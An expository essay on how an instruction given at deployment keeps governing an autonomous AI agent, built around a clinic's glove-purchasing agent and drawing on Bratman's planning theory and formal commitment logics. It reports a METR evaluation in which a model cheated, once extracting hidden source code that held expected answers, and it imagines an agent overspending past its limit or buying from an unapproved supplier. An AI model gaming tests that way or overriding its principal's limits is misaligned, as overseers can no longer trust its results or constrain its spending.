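# How an instruction given at deployment governs an autonomous AI agent's later conduct

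## An instruction, an agent and the time between them

An autonomous AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Most recent agents are language-model agents, in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, runs in a loop that lets it use tools, see the results and act again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The deployment instruction is what the principal tells the agent at the start of the work about what to do and what to avoid. The principal expects the instruction to hold until the work ends or the principal withdraws it.

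The principal of an autonomous agent usually doesn't repeat instructions the way a supervisor standing beside a worker can, because the point of deploying the agent is to free the principal to do something else. What, then, connects an instruction with an act performed weeks later, if nobody has repeated the instruction in between? Philosophers of action have long asked much the same question about people who intend now to do something later. For a software agent, the answer depends on what the instruction demands and how the software works.

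### A clinic and its gloves

Suppose a clinic deploys a purchasing agent from 1 March to 30 June. On the first morning, the office manager gives it a written instruction to keep at least 14 days' supply of gloves, spend no more than $2,000 in any 30 days, ask before using a new supplier, and send a stock report on 15 June. Nobody at the clinic plans to mention these requirements again. The clinic uses 10 boxes of gloves a day at $6 a box, and delivery takes 5 days.

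A 14-day supply of gloves is 140 boxes, and the clinic uses another 50 while it waits for a delivery. The agent therefore has to order by the time stock falls to 190 boxes, unless a delivery is already on its way. Thirty days of gloves cost $1,800, which is $200 under the spending limit. If the price rises above $6.66 a box, the agent can't maintain the stock level and stay within the spending limit for long. The report is due 106 days after the manager wrote the instruction for it.

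These clauses are not all of one kind, and they can fail in different ways. The simplest kind of instruction sets a goal to achieve once: get 50 boxes delivered. When the boxes arrive the goal is finished and the agent can forget it. The clinic's manager gave no instruction like this, though the agent will set itself many such goals, one for each order, in the course of keeping the shelf full. Keeping the shelf full is a condition to maintain. No delivery completes it, and a perfect record up to 29 June can still end in failure on the 30th. The spending clause is a limit, and so is the supplier clause, which forbids a certain kind of purchase until someone at the clinic agrees to it. Limits that hold for as long as the instruction does are standing constraints. The report, finally, is an act tied to a later time. (An act can also be tied to an event, as when an agent must telephone the manager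 if a delivery fails to arrive.)

In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, Yao, Alechina and Logan treat an agent's run as a finite series of states and write goals as formulas about that series. F φ is true if φ holds in at least one state from now on. G ψ is true if ψ holds in every state from now to the last. ψ U φ is true if φ holds at some point and ψ holds in every state before it, as when a rover must reach a place without falling into a hole on the way. They credit the agent for an F goal when φ first comes true, but for a G goal only in the last state, because the agent can still break it until then.

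On this scheme the stock level and the spending limit look the same, since both require something to be true throughout. They differ in what happens if the agent does nothing. An idle agent stays within $2,000 and never contacts a new supplier, but the stock of gloves falls by 10 boxes a day. For Yao and colleagues, a formula that must hold throughout has no plan of its own and only restricts the choice and execution of other plans. That is enough for a spending limit, but keeping gloves in stock also requires someone to place orders. Their own example of a robot's battery combines the two forms: the robot must recharge at some point (F) and must never let the battery run flat (G).

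The report fits less well. "F report sent" is true even if the agent sends the report on 2 March, when it is of no use to the clinic. A designer can add the date to the formula as a further condition, but no plan can make 15 June arrive. The agent has to be running on that day, and something has to make it act on the sentence about the report.

Even the limit is harder to keep than it looks, because it covers the agent's past spending as well as the current order. An order for 300 boxes costs $1,800, which is within the limit if the agent spent nothing in the previous 29 days and far outside it if the agent placed the same order last week. The agent therefore needs a record of its past orders to tell whether a new one is allowed.

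### How the agent runs

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes an agent as a decision-maker in a closed loop and splits it into two parts. The generative model reasons and proposes actions. The software around it checks, carries out, bounds and records those actions. Engineers commonly call this software the harness.

On an ordinary morning in April, a timer starts the harness, which assembles a text. The text begins with the system prompt, a standing text that the deployer writes and the harness normally supplies afresh each time it calls the model. Descriptions of the available tools (a stock database, an ordering form, email) come next, followed by the recent history of the work. The model reads the whole text and generates a continuation, which might be a request to query the stock database. The harness runs the query, adds the result (188 boxes) to the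 text, and submits the longer text to the model. This time the continuation is an order for 50 boxes. The harness places the order, adds the confirmation and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message with no request in it. Everything then stops, and no background process runs between one morning and the next to track the days left until 15 June.

The context window is the maximum length of text that the model can take in at one step. Four months of stock readings, order confirmations and supplier letters may well exceed it. Harnesses deal with this in two main ways, often together. One is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary, which the model usually writes. The other is storage outside the window, in files or a database, from which the agent can fetch a passage when it needs one. A stored file affects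 a step only if something puts its contents into the text for that step. Nowaczyk therefore counts memory among the parts that engineers must design with care, with a record of where each item came from and how up to date it is.

Training sets the model's numerical parameters before the clinic uses it, and in an ordinary deployment they do not change between March and June. The parameters give the model general dispositions, such as following a system prompt or giving a manager's words more weight than a salesman's, but they contain nothing about this clinic. The manager's sentence of 1 March leaves no trace inside the model after the step that read it.

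The instruction can therefore affect an act in June only if some text that carries it, whether the original wording, a summary or a note in a file, is present when the model generates the step. The model's trained dispositions must then turn that text into the right behaviour. A person acting on an earlier resolution may not be so different, except that for every step an agent takes, one can identify, at least in principle, the exact text the model was given.

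An engineer can also enforce the $2,000 limit in code, by making the ordering tool reject any purchase that would take the total for the last 30 days over the limit. Nowaczyk recommends this kind of arrangement. In his running example, an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles can issue only reversible commands within preset bounds, and if any check fails, the system takes no action and calls a human. The clinic's limit would then hold whether or not the model had read it, because the code would enforce it in place of the instruction. But someone has to translate the instruction into code, which is easy for a sum of money and much harder for the phrase "new supplier". A spending check in the ordering tool also will not send a report.

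### How long agents can work alone

Readers may look for reassurance in measurements of how well agents do long tasks. The best-known come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the update's headline result that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

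A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. That figure therefore does not mean that an agent can be left alone for a week, a reading METR rejects outright in the questions and answers that accompany its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. In a truly long task, the later steps make sense only to someone who knows what was tried in the earlier ones.

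By that standard, most of the clinic's tasks are very short. Checking a shelf and placing an order might take a person ten minutes, and the agent does it on 122 mornings. The job is long because the agent has to keep track of the rolling total, the clause about suppliers that may not matter until May, and the date in June across all those mornings. An agent with a horizon of a week on software tasks could still fail to do this, and one with a much shorter horizon might manage it if its harness were good.

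The success rate also matters. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to an earlier edition of the chart because succeeding half the time is little evidence of reliability. The objection has some force for a standing constraint. If an agent had a 99% chance of respecting the spending limit each day, and the days were independent, it would have about a 29% chance of respecting it on all 122 days. Assuming independence is surely too simple, though. METR reports that on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so failures cluster in particular tasks. An agent that handles the limit correctly on one routine morning will probably do so on most others, and the main risk is that it fails when something unusual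 happens.

The kind of task also limits the results. METR's earlier suite consisted mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that were self-contained, clearly specified and possible to score automatically. The November update adds longer, more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

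Figures from inside companies are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working on their own in October succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, perhaps the task in those data most like watching a shelf of gloves. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. His figure depends on his own adjustments for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but 16 minutes is too far short of a working week for those adjustments to account for the difference.

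### Four ways to fail

The clinic's manager most needs to know whether the sentence she wrote in March will still govern the agent in June, and none of these measurements isolates that. There are four ways the sentence might stop governing the agent.

The instruction may be lost. Suppose the manager typed it as an ordinary first message instead of putting it in the system prompt. In late April the history outgrows the context window, and the summary that replaces it keeps the stock level and the spending limit but omits the clause about suppliers. When a cheaper seller turns up in May, nothing in the model's context rules it out, and the agent orders from it. Experiments would have to establish how often compaction omits a clause like this.

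An instruction can also be present but not acted on when it applies. On 15 June the system prompt, which the model receives as input, still contains the sentence about the report. The timer starts the agent, the database shows 210 boxes, no order is necessary, and the run ends without the model taking any step to follow that sentence. A harness designed to run the model less often might produce the same result by starting the agent only when stock falls to 190. If that does not happen on the 15th, the model does not run that day.

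An agent can also act on the instruction at the right time but misread it. If it takes "any 30 days" to mean a calendar month, it may buy 300 boxes on 20 April and 300 more on 5 May, spending $1,800 in each month but $3,600 in 16 days. "At least 14 days' supply" is ambiguous because the manager did not say whether boxes on a lorry count. With 90 boxes on the shelf and 50 on the way, the requirement is met if they count, but the stock is five days short if they don't.

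Finally, an agent may receive the instruction in time and understand it correctly, but give more weight to something else. The shelf is at 145 boxes, nothing is on order, and the agent has spent $1,950 in the past 30 days. It orders 50 boxes anyway, because the approaching shortage influences its next step more than the spending limit does. Something similar may explain why METR (2026), in an evaluation reported in June, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR counts as cheating both exploiting a bug in the test environment and using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result is imperfect evidence that models override instructions, because a bug that no rule mentions is a gap in the instruction, and exploiting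 it is closer to misreading the instruction than to overriding it. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts can affect the rate.

These failures can be hard for a manager to tell apart. If no report arrives on 15 June, a summary made in April may have left out the instruction, or the instruction may have been in the model's context while the model went on counting boxes. To find out, someone has to check what was in the context that day, if the model ran at all. The fix depends on the cause. Putting the instruction in the system prompt protects it against a bad summary, but does not help if the agent takes "any 30 days" to mean a calendar month.

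## Intending now to act later

The clinic's manager would have less reason to worry about a human clerk than about the agent. A clerk who agreed on 1 March to send a stock report on 15 June would probably send it, even if nobody mentioned it again. In the meantime, he would have a distal intention, which is an intention formed now to do something later. The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives the best-known account of such intentions, the planning theory.

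Many philosophers started from actions and asked what makes it true that someone raises an arm intentionally. A standard answer was that the movement stands in the right relation to a desire (to get a cab) and a belief (that raising an arm will bring one). This answer doesn't require a separate state of intending. Donald Davidson had defended a view of this kind, but he came to think that it could not account for intentions about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. This person has an intention but has not yet taken any action that the intention could be a feature of.

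Some philosophers still deny that intention is a separate state. Michael Thompson holds that to intend an action is already to be on the way to doing it, however little has happened yet. But the same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man who means to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. He plausibly still intends to take the shortest route, though it is hard to maintain that he is on the way to doing so.

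### Desires, predictions and resolutions

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) uses an example to distinguish intention from desire. He can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish his paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. Intentions, unlike ordinary desires, must meet a demand he calls strong consistency, which requires that a person could carry out all of his intentions together in a world where his beliefs are true.

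An intention is also more than a prediction about oneself. A commuter who hears of a rail strike may be certain that she will be late on Monday without intending to be. If the union calls off the strike, she only has to revise her prediction, whereas if she had intended to be late, she would have to find another way to be late.

Ginet's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a 2009 book by the philosopher Richard Holton, calls a resolution a special sort of intention. People make resolutions when they expect temptation. Holton argues in the abstracts of his *Bibliography* that temptation typically shifts judgement as well as desire, so a smoker who gave up on Sunday may sincerely think by Monday evening that a cigarette would be best. He therefore identifies weakness of will with giving up one's resolutions too readily, which is different from acting against one's better judgement. The clerk's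 intention to send a report is not a resolution, because nothing tempts him to withhold the figures.

A proximal intention is an intention to do something now, and a distal intention is an intention to do something later. These are Alfred Mele's terms. *Evolutionarily primitive social entities* (Kaufmann, 2026) lists them beside Bratman's "present-directed" and "future-directed" and two other pairs. Kaufmann's example of a distal intention is a decision in the morning to cook dinner in the evening. For that decision to lead to dinner, the cook has to notice at some point that it is evening. She then intends to cook now, in this kitchen, with whatever is in the fridge, details that the morning's intention mostly left open.

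Elisabeth Pacherie adds a third level, the motor intention, which guides the hand to the handle of the pan. A blog post titled *the will* describes how this might work, with an active intention suppressing competing plans for movement to some degree, and the same happening at each lower level as the finer details are settled. This begins only once the intention is active. A cook who decided in the morning to make dinner may still have that intention at seven o'clock but be too absorbed in a novel to start cooking.

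### A flight home

In the running example of Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman is staying at a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That intention plays three roles in his thinking and conduct that a wish to be home would not.

A man who intends to go from his hotel to the airport has to work out how to get there. If it were time to leave and he still had no idea, his plan would suffer from means-end incoherence. He need not work it out at once. At any point, he has to fill in the plan only as far as he believes is necessary by then to carry it out.

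His plans also screen out some of the solutions. There is an afternoon limousine to the airport, but he is already planning to meet an old friend in the afternoon, so the limousine is inadmissible. He does not weigh its comfort against the pleasure of the meeting. A cab and a bus remain, and between those he weighs speed and convenience against cost in the ordinary way. (How strict such a screen should be is a question about when to reopen a plan.)

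When a person intends now to act later, the intention controls what he does when the time comes. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. A desire for a cab would be only one influence among others on what he did.

On Thursday this plan has large gaps. Bratman has not yet decided when to leave the hotel or how to travel, and he has good reason to wait. Planning every detail now would take effort, some of which would be wasted if his plans changed late, and by Sunday he will know more about the traffic. The plan is also nested. Flying home includes getting to the airport, which includes finding a cab, and he can take the bus instead without changing the flight. His wife, who is meeting him when he lands, can plan her evening around the flight without knowing anything about the cab.

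### Why plan ahead at all

One could, after all, cross each bridge on coming to it. Bratman's case for doing otherwise runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning takes time and other resources, so agents like us often can't work out what to do at the moment of acting.
2. We need to coordinate our present acts with our own later acts and with those of other people.
3. Partial plans that we settle in advance, and hold fairly stable, serve both needs.
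4. So agents like us have reason to form intentions for the future and to hold them fairly stable.

The needs in the first two premises are independent. A driver with nobody to meet still benefits from choosing her exit before she reaches it at speed. An agent that could reason instantly would still have to make its later conduct dependable for other people. Bratman also points out that the ability to plan is useful whatever one's goals are, so the argument does not depend on any particular goal.

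The third premise is more open to dispute. In his lecture notes *Bratman on Intention*, Holton (2009) asks why a judgement would not do as well as an intention. A traveller could conclude on Thursday that the Sunday flight is best and remember this on Sunday. Perhaps that would often be enough. But if two flights are equally good, the traveller cannot choose between them by judging which is better, and the person waiting at the airport still needs to know which one to expect. Judgement can also give way under temptation, as it does for Holton's smoker, when he most needs something to hold him to his earlier decision.

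If all three premises are true, they show that agents benefit from making plans and mostly keeping them. It does not obviously follow that an agent should keep a plan on an occasion when dropping it would be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the dilemma. If the benefits of the general practice give a person a reason for each act that falls under it, then deciding to do something foolish creates a reason to do it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. If the benefits of the practice do not give a reason for the single act, the argument seems to support a habit of acting irrationally.

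In his later work, Bratman softens the dilemma in two ways. He argues that coherent plans let a person govern himself, which is valuable apart from its results. He also adopts John Broome's idea that the demand for coherence applies to combinations of attitudes. It is irrational to intend an end, believe that a certain means is necessary, and not intend the means, but a person can fix this by giving up the end. Coherence therefore doesn't require someone with a foolish plan to carry it out. But someone who drops every plan as soon as it becomes inconvenient is also coherent, so the case for keeping plans stable has to rest on the drawbacks of repeatedly reconsidering them and on other people's reliance on them.

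### Two bombers

A planner usually foresees more than he intends. In Bratman's test case, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, two wartime pilots both want to weaken Enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrifying the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows this will kill the children in the school next to it, but after worrying about it a great deal, he has concluded that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs this harm. Both pilots expect to kill the children, but Bratman holds that only Terror Bomber intends to, because the deaths are a side effect of Strategic Bomber's plan.

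The three roles of intention suggest that the pilots differ in more than how they would describe themselves. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he must find out when they are in class. He can't also drop leaflets that would empty the school beforehand, and if the school moved across town, he would follow it. Strategic Bomber doesn't need the school timetable, has no reason in his plan to keep the children where they are, and would fly on to the plant if the school moved.

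Bratman thinks a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it, so he can accept that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally but does not intend to kill them. His example is a pair of linked video games. A player aims at two targets, one with each hand, knowing that the machines shut down if both are about to be hit. If he hits the first target by skill, he hits it intentionally. But if he had also intended to hit it, then by symmetry he must have intended to hit the second, and he would have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together. Yet trying for both was a sensible strategy. Bratman concludes that the player intended to do something, but not to hit that target. This distinction allows people to be held responsible for more than they intended.

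Di Nucci objects that the story of the bombers leaves out what they believe. Suppose both think that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken Enemy. Terror Bomber has then chosen to aim at the children even though he thought destroying the plant would work too, and Di Nucci argues that this choice explains why he is the worse of the two. If their beliefs differ, Strategic Bomber might have acted as Terror Bomber did had he shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. Both points target the doctrine of double effect, on which causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible when intending it would not be. Neither point removes the difference between the pilots' plans. That difference is even clearer when the pilots share beliefs, because they then have different intentions despite having the same goal and the same beliefs about how to reach it.

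### Are intentions only beliefs and desires?

If that version of the case is possible, intentions cannot simply consist of the beliefs and goals that the pilots share. Many philosophers still hope to reduce intentions to beliefs and desires of some sort. David Velleman identifies an intention with a special kind of belief. *Velleman on Intention* (Holton 2009) explains this belief as an expectation about oneself that makes itself true, that one has because one wants it to come true, and that represents itself as being of this kind. The desire condition excludes an insomniac who stays awake because he believes he won't sleep. He may know that his belief is keeping him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake.

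Michael Ridge and, more recently, Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, analyze intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs about means. Defenders of this view can explain even the stability of intentions. The clerk might want both to send the report and to stop thinking about whether to send it.

Holton replies that intentions have to be consistent in a way that desires do not, and that people can form intentions at will, whereas nobody can decide to want an olive. People cannot decide to believe something either, and a belief alone does not move anyone to act. A person can settle on one of two equally good options without prior evidence that she would take it. Holton also reports Langton's puzzle about a box containing a card of whatever colour you believe it to be. Any belief about the colour would be correct, yet it is hard to see how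 to start forming one, whereas people form intentions all the time without this difficulty.

These replies are stronger against Velleman than against Ridge and Sinhababu. A defender of the desire view can say that deciding is simply acquiring a desire strong enough to settle the question, and some philosophers regard the special demand for consistency as a myth. Bratman called his 1984 argument against reduction indirect. He argued that if a theory that treats intentions as distinct states is plausible, that is a reason to accept that such states exist. The dispute remains open, but the planning theory could survive even if intentions reduce to desires and beliefs. A complex of desires and beliefs would function as an intention if it led the agent to work out means, ruled out incompatible options and controlled conduct at the right time.

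### An objection from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, draws on computational psychology to argue against two claims in Bratman's theory: that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it shifts a person's thinking from ends to means.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, compares the outcome with what it expected, and adjusts the value it gives to the action. In the model-based version, it also learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, so it can simulate a series of actions before taking any of them. The abstract equates planning with this kind of simulation. Its evidence comes from tasks in which people's first choice affects which options they have at the second. When experimenters change the second-stage rewards, or the probabilities that link the stages, people change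 their first choices too, so they are evidently looking ahead. But if looking ahead is planning, then planning is part of deliberation, and an intention can at best arise along with it. And since each simulated series of actions ends in an outcome, the agent chooses means and end together.

Much here depends on what "planning" means. Bratman can agree that people look ahead before they decide, as he presumably did before he settled on the Sunday flight. His intention settles whether to fly, and that raises the further question of whether to take the cab or the bus. The experiments don't show that people run the whole simulation again before each later act. They could hardly do so over several days, because reasoning takes time, which is Bratman's first premise. An agent that stores the result of a simulation and acts on it next week without repeating the simulation has something that functions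 as an intention. The abstract also leaves out coordination with other people, which is half of Bratman's case.

The objection is stronger against the idea that people switch cleanly from choosing ends to choosing means. People often find out whether a goal is worth having by working out what it would take. For example, someone who looks up the price of flights may decide to stay another week. Settling the end first and the means afterwards better describes how people fill in a plan than how they choose one.

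### The clinic's instruction as a partial plan

The manager's instruction has the form of a partial plan. It sets a stock level, a spending limit, a rule about suppliers and a date, but leaves open whom to buy from, how much to order and on which days. Bratman notes that "plan" can mean an abstract structure or the state of having such a plan. The sentences in the system prompt are a plan only in the abstract sense. We can ask whether they play the three roles in what the agent does without settling whether it can have intentions.

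The stock clause leaves the agent to work out the means of carrying it out. With 188 boxes on the shelf and nothing on the way, the agent has to decide what to order and from whom. The report may also require planning, long before it is due. If the manager wants figures for the whole spring, the agent has to start saving them in March.

The spending limit and the supplier clause should mainly rule out options. An order that would take the 30-day total to $2,100 is like the afternoon limousine, and the agent should not consider it at all. An agent that spends past the limit because the shelf is running low has treated the limit as one consideration among others. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and treat the limit as a target. It can foresee that it will spend about $1,800 every 30 days without aiming at that sum, as Strategic Bomber foresees the deaths without aiming at them.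 But if it began adding boxes to its orders to bring the total up to $2,000, it would be looking for ways to reach the limit and choosing purchases for that purpose, which the limit does not call for.

The report depends most on control at the right time. Bratman takes his cab at six if he sees that it is six. Similarly, the agent needs a run on 15 June in which the model connects the date with the clause.

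The clauses must be consistent with one another, but if the price of gloves rose enough, the agent could not maintain the stock level without exceeding the spending limit. A person whose own intentions conflicted in this way could drop whichever mattered less to him. The agent received both requirements from the manager, so it has to ask her which one to give up.

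## When a committed agent may drop a goal

A human clerk knows roughly when he may drop a task. He may drop it when he has done it, when it has become impossible, or when his manager has told him to forget it. Researchers in artificial intelligence tried to state such conditions exactly and used them to define commitment, so that an agent is committed to a goal if it keeps the goal until one of the stated conditions holds. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gave the best-known definition of this kind, as part of an attempt to put Bratman's theory into logic.

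### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque call a goal of this sort a persistent goal. Let x be the agent and p the condition it is to bring about. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, but with the older word GOAL where they write CHOOSE, the definition runs:

(P-GOAL x p) =
(BEL x ¬p) ∧
(GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧
(BEFORE [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)] ¬(GOAL x (LATER p)))

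BEL means "believes". LATER p means that p is false now and true at some later time, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. BEFORE a b means that a comes true before b does, if b ever does. In words, the agent believes that p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and does not stop wanting this until it believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

The clinic's report is a good example. Let p be "the manager has the stock report of 15 June". Between 1 March and 15 June, the agent may not drop this goal just because it is busy ordering gloves or has come to see the report as pointless. But whether it may drop the goal depends on what it believes. If the mail program reports a successful delivery when the message actually bounced, the agent may drop the goal even though the manager has no report.

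The other clauses fit the definition less well. The shelf may already be full on 1 March, in which case the stock level fails the first line of the definition. The spending limit could be treated as Yao and colleagues treat a condition that must hold throughout, and counted as achieved only at the end. Then p becomes "30 June has passed and no 30-day total went over $2,000". But if the agent overspends by $40 in April, p can never come true, so the second exit applies and the definition releases the agent from the spending limit for the rest of the deployment. To avoid this absurd result, the designer would have to give the agent a separate goal for each 30-day period, so that the limit still applies in later periods after a breach.

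Cohen and Levesque then build intention out of persistent goals. To intend an action a is to have a persistent goal of having done a directly after believing that one was about to do it:

(INTEND x a) = (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))

The question mark turns the belief into a test that must hold just before action a begins, and the semicolon means "and then". The test excludes accidents. If the agent sends the manager a folder of old invoices without realizing that it contains the finished report, the manager has the report, but the agent has not done what it intended to do. A second definition covers an agent that intends a result but has not chosen an action. This agent is committed to first believing that some action of its own will bring about the result, and then doing something that brings it about.

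### Willie and the beer

Cohen and Levesque illustrated the problem with an imaginary household robot called Willie. Payne (2017) quotes Willie's three failures for robotics students in *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions*. In the first, the owner asks for a beer and Willie agrees to bring one. Twenty minutes later there is no beer, and Willie explains that it had intended to fetch one but decided to do something else. A robot with a persistent goal could not do this, because Willie had neither delivered the beer nor come to believe that it couldn't.

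The manufacturer rebuilds Willie to be more committed. The owner asks for a beer again, hears what brand it is and says never mind. A minute later Willie arrives with the beer, as the definition above requires.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call a commitment with only those two exits fanatical. They add a third exit by making the goal relative to a background condition q, which is typically the agent's reason for having the goal. The last part of the definition, in their slightly different notation, becomes:

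(UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

The agent now wants p to be true at some point (◇p) until it believes that p is achieved, that p is impossible, or that q is false. If q is "the owner wants a beer", the agent can drop the goal when the owner says "never mind", because it then believes that q is false.

In the last and hardest episode, the owner asks for the one remaining beer. Willie picks it up, starts back, then deliberately smashes the bottle and rolls away. Asked to explain, it replies that commitments lapse when they become impossible to fulfil, and that this one had. Willie would be right if the theory consisted only of the exit conditions, but Levesque and colleagues also require that an agent's goals be consistent with one another and with its beliefs. Willie knew that no beer could reach the owner once the bottle was broken, so it could not choose to break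 the bottle while still having the goal of delivering the beer. It must have dropped that goal before the smash, when no exit condition was met. Creel and colleagues prove a related result for their own version of the theory: an agent that intends b, and always believes that doing a would prevent b for ever, cannot intend to do a and then b. Neither argument applies if Willie juggles the bottle without ever thinking that it might break.

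### Withdrawing an instruction

For the purchasing agent, let q be "the clinic still wants this". On 10 May the manager writes that head office will produce the stock reports from now on. After reading the message, the agent believes that q is false, so it may drop the report under the third exit, even if it could still produce it. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, use the same device to make one agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about what another agent intends. The condition can also include an end date, as Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote. The end date in the clinic's instruction is 30 June.

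The formula only permits the agent to drop the goal p when it believes that q is false, but an employer who withdraws an instruction means that the agent must stop. An agent that believes p is impossible has to give the goal up to remain consistent. Believing that q is false creates no such requirement, because an agent can consistently want to deliver a report that nobody wants. Even a Willie with the third exit could hear "never mind" and bring the beer anyway without violating the definition. If withdrawal is to bind the agent, the designer has to add a rule that the goal ends when the agent believes q is false.

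The exit also requires the agent to believe that q is false. Suppose that the clinic's telephone is dead and nobody has answered an email for a week. The agent is no longer sure that the clinic wants gloves, but it has no clear belief that the clinic doesn't, so it keeps the goal and continues to order them. A designer could instead let the goal lapse as soon as the agent stops believing q, but then a manager who took a week's holiday might come back to an empty shelf. Neither rule is obviously right for gloves, and in practice one would want the agent to ask.

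Levesque and colleagues mainly study commitment between partners. Their example is a convoy of two cars in which A leads B until B knows the way home. If each driver has only a private commitment, A may realise that he does not know where B lives, correctly conclude that the goal is impossible, and speed off, leaving B confused. They therefore define joint commitment so that a partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible takes on the goal of making this known to the other. Under this definition, an agent would have to tell the manager when the last glove supplier went out of business.

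In another respect, the joint version suits the clinic badly. Partners can use q to dissolve their commitment only when they mutually believe that q is false, which Levesque and colleagues describe as an agreement to dissolve it. The manager needs the agent to hear her, but she should not need its agreement.

### The clinic closes in May

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) compares three commitment strategies for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic notion instead of defining it in terms of goals, and they model the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open to the agent. Something is an option if it comes about on at least one branch.

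Suppose the clinic closes permanently on 20 May. The landlord locks the building, and the manager tells the agent about the closure the same day. Her email address still works. The agent has two unfinished intentions: to get 50 boxes of gloves into the clinic's storeroom and to send the June report.

A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. It goes on sending couriers to a locked door, and it also sends the report. A single-minded agent keeps an intention only while it believes it can still achieve it. It drops the storeroom goal, but it can still write the report on the clinic's glove stock, so it sends it to the former manager on 15 June even though the clinic no longer exists.

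An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while what it intends is still one of its goals, so it can drop both the goal and the intention on 20 May. Rao and Georgeff's axiom doesn't specify when an agent drops a goal. They do require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, which rules out the storeroom goal. But if no rule connects the news of the closure with the goal of reporting, the open-minded agent sends the report just as the single-minded one does. Open-mindedness therefore helps only if somebody has told the agent whose wishes its goals depend on, which q specified in the earlier definition.

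Rao and Georgeff match their strategies to the older ones by assuming a competent agent, one whose beliefs are true. Fanatical commitment then corresponds to the single-minded strategy, and relativised commitment to the open-minded one. Payne's slides use "fanatical" for the blind strategy, so the word is best avoided. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. The clinic might prefer something closer to the reverse, an agent that keeps its ends until the manager changes them but can switch to a cheaper delivery service.

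Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention for ever, since otherwise it might put off acting indefinitely. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually come to believe that it has. With the building locked, under these assumptions the agent must come to believe, falsely, that the boxes are in the storeroom.

### Little Nell

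None of these strategies allows an agent to drop a goal merely because the goal is going to be achieved. A rule that allowed this could make an agent drop a goal because it expected its own efforts to succeed, as Drew McDermott showed with an example in 1982. A villain has tied Nell to a railway track, and Dudley intends to rescue her before the train comes. Dudley is good at rescues, so he believes that he will succeed and Nell will be safe. But if Nell is going to be safe, there is no need to rescue her, so Dudley drops his intention. He then has no reason to think she will be safe, so he forms the intention again, while the train gets closer. *The little nell problem* (Thomason, 2018) proposes a solution.

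The purchasing agent could make the same mistake with a notes file. On Monday morning it plans to order 50 boxes that afternoon, so it records that they will arrive on Saturday. In the afternoon it reads the note, assumes the boxes are already on the way, and doesn't order them.

The definition of a persistent goal blocks this reasoning because it lets the agent drop the goal as achieved only if the agent believes that p is already true, not just that p will be true. Rao and Georgeff block it differently. Their agent believes it will succeed if it carries out its intended actions and keeps track of its beliefs along the way, and it can also work out that it may fail otherwise. Its confidence therefore depends on keeping the intention and gives it no reason to drop that intention.

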